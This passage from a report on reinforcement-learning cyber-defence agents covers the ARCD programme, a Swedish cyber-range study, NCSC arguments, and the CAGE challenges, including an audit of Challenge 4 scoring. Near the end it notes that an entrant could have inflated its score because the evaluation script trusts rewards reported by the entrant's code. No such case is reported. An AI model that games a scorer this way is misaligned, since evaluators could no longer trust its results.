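Most agents also faced only a few attackers, usually scripted ones, which can hide an agent's weaknesses. When BAE Systems trained new attackers specifically to beat the winner of the second CAGE challenge, the winner proved highly exploitable. BAE then trained defenders against a growing collection of attackers, which made the defenders harder to exploit. Trustworthy AI's agent was due to face a five-day exercise with human attackers, ARCD's first, but the newsletter came out before it took place.

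### A Swedish test against people, and against doing nothing

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) provides many of the numbers missing from ARCD's accounts. Researchers from KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency trained agents in a simulator and tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines. The study was separate from ARCD, so it can't measure how well ARCD's agents would do, but it tests the same idea under harder conditions.

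In each of 134 episodes, an automated attacker had two hours to break into the network. The "Guided" version took a direct route to the payroll server, while the "Exploratory" version roamed more widely. A defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but had no command to reverse either action. At every 30-second step, the defender was penalised for each machine the attacker held and each machine the defender had disabled. Switching off one office computer at the start would add about 1,200 points to the penalty by the end.

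The team compared two reinforcement learning agents with a simple rule that disabled or isolated whatever triggered an alert, and with a baseline that took no action. One of the agents had trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. Five people with experience of analysing logs also did the task.

| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, users | Exploratory attacker, no users | Exploratory attacker, users |
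|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on clean alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missed alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

These are average total costs, so lower is better. Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender. This attacker took few valuable machines, and the scenario gave heavy weight to keeping machines available. Against the Exploratory attacker, the agent trained with imperfect alerts did better than doing nothing, though its results varied widely.

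Nyberg and colleagues state in their abstract that the reinforcement learning agents were more efficient overall than the simple rule. On total cost, only the agent trained with imperfect alerts did better overall than the rule. The other agent limited the attacker's gains more than any other defender, but it disabled so many machines that its total cost was higher than the rule's in all four conditions.

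The automated defenders did much worse when simulated users were active. The users' emails, logins and file transfers raised the false alert rate for each type of attack activity from 1.7% to 3.3% per step. Against the Guided attacker, the penalty rose by about 80% for the agent trained with imperfect alerts and roughly doubled for the other agent and the rule. The agent trained with imperfect alerts had trained at less than a third of the false alert rate in this test, so training with realistic rates might help.

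The human defenders did well through restraint. Against the Guided attacker, they allowed slightly more damage than the better agent did, but they lost 815 points for their own defensive actions, while the agent lost 4,157. Only five people took part, and the three who faced this attacker did no better than if they had done nothing. Still, such a large difference in points lost for defensive actions is unlikely to be due to chance.

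Nyberg and colleagues also list problems that probably would not have shown up in a simulator. An early version of the blocking command also cut off the machine's alerts, so the defender stopped receiving them. Simulated users turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off. Some commands never ran because a message queue was full. At one point the attacker was barely working, and the team credited its agents with stopping it until it compared them with the do-nothing defender and found the fault.

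### Why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers

In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that this kind of difficulty gives attackers an advantage. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) starts from the idea that an attacker's problems are mostly technical and a defender's mostly political. Chismon's first point, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), is that an attacking program gets a signal when it succeeds, because the break-in works or the malware contacts its controller. A defending program often gets no such signal, since a quiet network may be well protected or may not be under attack.

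Chismon's second point is that a failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down the live system it was meant to protect. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging any automation by its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and by how critical the system is. The NCSC is itself building the AI-based Cyber Shield, but Chismon wrote that organisations cannot yet rely on AI agents for defence.

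The Swedish results support his second point. Simulation partly addresses the first, because a simulator tracks which machines the attacker controls and can reward the defender accordingly. That signal is unavailable on a live network, where the agent can neither reliably check its work nor safely learn from its errors.

Chismon's conclusion is harder to apply to the platforms ARCD had in mind. On a drone with no cyber specialist and a poor communications link, there may be nobody to weigh each action, and without an agent there is no response at all. An agent could still make things worse, as most of the Swedish ones did. To reduce that risk, Exalens added "rules of engagement" in the second phase of VIRA, which restrict the actions the agent may choose. Frazer-Nash says an earlier NCSC briefing paper had recommended this measure.

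## What have the CAGE challenges tested, and how far can their scores be trusted?

ARCD's suppliers mostly tested their agents in their own scenarios, so their scores are hard to compare. The CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) give every entrant the same network, attackers and scoring rules. They are run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US share defence research. The scores separate strong defenders from weak ones but can't reliably rank close rivals. In the latest challenge, part of the score depends little on how well the network was defended.

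### Who built the simulator, and what did Dstl contribute?

All four challenges run on CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). Maxwell Standen, lead author of the 2021 paper describing it, worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, which is separate from Dstl. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the main analysis of the second challenge, also came entirely from that group.

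Dstl's part is harder to establish. In its October 2021 notice for Python developers, Dstl wrote that CAGE had been running since the start of 2020. It wanted them to build a visual display of the simulated network, add more actions for attackers and defenders, write new agents, and share code with partners in Australia and on the US West Coast. The notice shows only what Dstl planned to buy, and these developers can't have worked on the first challenge, which had come out two months earlier. The software credits that TTCP published with the fourth challenge list 18 people, including Joshua Collyer, a co-author of the YAWNING TITAN paper, but don't give their employers.

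Dstl's funding of later repairs is better documented. Through ARCD, it paid for the Alan Turing Institute's corrected version of the second challenge, CybORG++.

### Recognising a known attacker

In each of the first two challenges, released in August 2021 and April 2022, a single agent had to defend a small enterprise network of 13 machines. In the third, in September 2022, a team of agents had to protect a network of drones. The fourth, in 2024, used a larger enterprise network with five defenders.

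In Challenge 2, the attacker starts with full control of one office machine and tries to reach a server that a factory needs to operate. There are three scripted attackers. B-line knows the network and takes the shortest route, Meander explores and takes over each part of the network before moving on, and Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender overreacts. At each step, the defender chooses one of 145 actions. (Lohn and colleagues counted 158, but eleven actions that can target any of 13 machines, plus two that need no target, make 145.) Its reward is

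$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,d$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers the attacker fully controls, $b$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The best possible score is zero.

The organisers ran each entry against each attacker for 1,000 episodes of 30 steps, 1,000 of 50 and 1,000 of 100. Kiely and colleagues sorted the 18 entries into single learned agents, ensembles that vote on each action, hierarchical agents, and methods without deep learning. A hierarchical agent has several policies, often one trained against each attacker, and a selector that chooses between them. Hierarchical agents generally did best, although one was among the worst entries against the Meander attacker. The winning entry, from Cardiff University, combined a hierarchy of PPO agents with hand-written rules.

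The hierarchical approach worked partly because entrants could train against the attackers they would face, whereas a real defender has no complete list of attackers. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2022) describes the agent with which Foley, Highnam, Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis won Challenge 1. GCHQ funded that work, not Dstl. Their B-line specialist averaged −10.80 against B-line but −61.05 against Meander. With the selector, the average over both attackers was −8.43, almost the same as the −8.41 achieved when the agent was told which attacker it faced.

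Kiely and colleagues concluded that deep reinforcement learning was a suitable candidate for cyber defence. The results of Challenge 2 support that conclusion but provide little evidence on whether learning beats good rules. The only entry without deep learning was a search method so slow that it completed two episodes per test, and the organisers' own rule-based defender did nothing but restore machines.

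### Small changes to the network

An Apple team that took second place then tested its six entries on altered versions of the network. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, swapped the identities of four office machines in one version and two servers in another, which also changed their operating systems. In a third version, they gave the attacker extra routes from the office machines to the servers. These are the total scores of three of the entries:

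| Defender | Original network | Office machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles (second place) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| PPO, trained on a series of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| PPO, single tuned agent | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

Like the standard agents in YAWNING TITAN, these agents had learned how to act on each machine rather than on each kind of machine. Some had also learned to set up decoy services that work only on certain operating systems. Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps less realistic than the extra routes, since defenders usually know what their machines run. Even after the swaps, the agents did far better than the restore-only rule, which scored about −824.

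The team also made Meander less efficient by letting it waste turns attacking machines it already held. Simple defenders did better against this version, but five of the six learned ones did worse. The second-placed agent's loss rose by 38%, from 19.45 to 26.83 points over 100 steps. The new attacker was less predictable and would also retake machines it had lost.

Some of what agents learned came from faults in the simulator. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that one decoy was mislabelled as another, only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, and some break-ins were missing from the defender's observations. They corrected these faults and wrote MiniCAGE, a simplified version of the simulator that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many simulations run in parallel. Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE for their reward experiments. Emerson and colleagues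 didn't re-score the original entries, so it is unclear whether the corrections would change the ranking.

### Challenge 4: counting users' lost work

The fourth challenge is closer to the military networks ARCD had in mind. In its scenario, a fictional country flies reconnaissance drones from a base, and an enemy attacks the base's network through a contractor. There are five defenders, with two on each of the two deployed networks and one on the headquarters network. Each security zone has 4 to 16 machines, and the number changes between episodes. The contractor's network has no defender, so the attacker always keeps a foothold there.

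Simulated users on every machine do local work or contact services elsewhere. The defending team starts at zero and loses points when a user can't work, can't reach a service or connects to a compromised one, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalties change over the three phases of the mission. For example, restoring a machine takes five steps. If its user tries to work during three of them, the team loses 3 points in the first phase, but 30 if the machine is in an operational zone whose mission is under way. A defender can therefore lose more points by repairing a machine at the wrong time than by leaving it alone.

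TTCP designed the challenge to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. The organisers' principal finding was that hand-written rules won, according to *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026). The paper credits the rules with avoiding invalid actions, filtering alerts, managing traffic according to the mission phase and repairing machines selectively. The leading entry scored −113.81, while a learned defender called KEEP came fifth of 14 with −193.68.

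Learned defenders have since narrowed the gap. H-MARL Expert, released after the contest, scored −129.53, which would have placed it third. A version that also learned its top-level controller scored −181.62, so H-MARL Expert's better score is probably due in part to human expertise.

Dudman and Bull, of the company Riskaware, used Challenge 4 to test whether one agent could defend networks of different sizes. Their agent turns its observations into a graph, and a neural network summarises the graph in 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent then chooses one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and separate code picks the machine.

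They trained a single agent on all five parts of the network and put a copy in each. The copies scored −2,048 on average, compared with −2,825 for ordinary PPO agents and −6,650 for doing nothing. Five separately trained agents of the same design scored −2,773, so most of the improvement seems to have come from pooling experience across the network. This result is encouraging for networks that change, but the copies still lost 18 times as many points as the contest's winner. Dudman and Bull point out that the best entries were designed specifically for the contest.

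### Orders that never ran

In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski of the Rochester Institute of Technology published *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of Challenge 4. It examines KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which later researchers use for comparison because their developers released the code and trained models. The developers of the four entries that beat KEEP in the contest did not release theirs.

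When retested, KEEP scored −191.34 and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, averaged over four runs of 100 episodes. Each score was within the margin of error of its published figure.

The problem is how the simulator handles busy agents. Actions in Challenge 4 take one to five steps, and according to the documentation, agents should wait until the current one finishes. If an agent sends another order too early, the simulator discards it without an error message and records that the agent slept. The standard observations don't show whether an agent is busy. In 2024 the maintainers had described the discarding as intended, and Dudman and Bull had made their agents wait because of it. Rice and colleagues added a measurement of its effect on scores.

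They also found that the team loses a point each time it orders a machine to be restored, even if the simulator discards the order. The official reward tables for Challenge 4 don't list this penalty, and applying it to discarded orders penalises the team for restores that never happened. A fixed penalty for restoring is reasonable in itself, and Challenge 2 had one.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added code that checks whether an agent is busy. The audit compared each defender with and without this check over the same 100 episodes:

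| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Points lost to the restore charge | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |

H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions at every step in both tests. Its loss more than doubled only because the scoring penalised it for about 146 discarded orders an episode. With the check on, the penalty for restore orders also accounts for 40 of the 51 points separating it from KEEP, so its lead comes mostly from sending fewer of those orders and much less from protecting users' work better.

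The same fault could mislead anyone studying human supervision. Rice and colleagues added an automated supervisor that knew which machines were infected and ordered the defending agents to restore them. The actions carried out on the network were identical whether the supervisor sent orders at any time or waited for agents to be free, but the scores differed. The team scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone when orders could come at any time, while the difference was only 5.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when the supervisor waited.

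Defenders built from language models are vulnerable too. Castro and colleagues built one, told it to stay active and gave it no option to sleep. When Rice and colleagues re-examined it, 101 of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode fell into a group in which it typically ordered an analysis while still setting up a decoy. The simulator discards such orders. Castro and colleagues had compared the model with a retrained KEEP against five attackers, but over only two episodes, which is too few to establish which was better.

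### Is first place better than second?

KEEP draws each action at random according to the probabilities its policy gives, rather than always taking the most probable one. The official evaluation script doesn't fix these random draws, so running it again gives a different score. According to the audit, KEEP's random choices explain 88.9% of the variation between episodes, and differences between the scenarios explain the rest.

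The standard deviation is 59.39 points from KEEP's choices and 21.03 from the scenarios. The standard error of an average over 100 episodes is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 6.3$$

The top two entries in the contest scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. The leaderboard doesn't include any measure of their variability, but if it was similar to KEEP's, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 6.3 × √2, or about 8.9 points. Two equally good defenders would then score at least 4.65 points apart about 60% of the time. The contest would have needed roughly 1,400 episodes per entry for a gap that small to be statistically significant. Challenge 2 was better designed in this respect, with 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and length.

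The 80-point gap between the winner and KEEP is far too large to put down to this kind of chance. But one trained model's score doesn't show how well its training method usually works. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times after correcting faults in how its training program used random numbers. The retrained models scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only one matched the released model.

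An entrant could also have changed its own score, because the evaluation script adds up the rewards reported by the entrant's code instead of taking them directly from the simulator. TTCP reserved the right to remove entries that exploited an unfair advantage, and the audit reports no case of anyone doing this.

### What the scores still show

KEEP reduces the loss from about 6,600 points with no defence to about 190, and the audit's corrections are all far smaller than that reduction. However, KEEP achieved this against a single scripted attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote another that gained full control of machines faster and concentrated on disrupting them. Against it, KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's to −843, roughly six times their usual losses. In their 2025 paper, Kiely and colleagues also tested the top four teams' best agents against stealthier and more aggressive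 attackers, but the public leaderboard shows only scores against the standard attacker.

A defender can also score well while causing a lot of unnecessary disruption. Only 45.6% of the machines KEEP restored were infected just before the restore finished. The figure rises to 71.6% if a restore counts as correct whenever the defender had seen an unresolved alert, but ordinary users cause some of those alerts. On a real network, the owner of a healthy machine would still lose access while it was being rebuilt.

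The audit covers only Challenge 4 and makes no claims about simulators that don't share CybORG's control code, so it doesn't undermine results from YAWNING TITAN or PrimAITE. Challenge 2 can't have had the discarded-order fault, because every action there finishes in one step.

Rice and colleagues also say they know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning. ARCD's work on a drone and a copy of a warship's control system is consistent with this, since both were trials.
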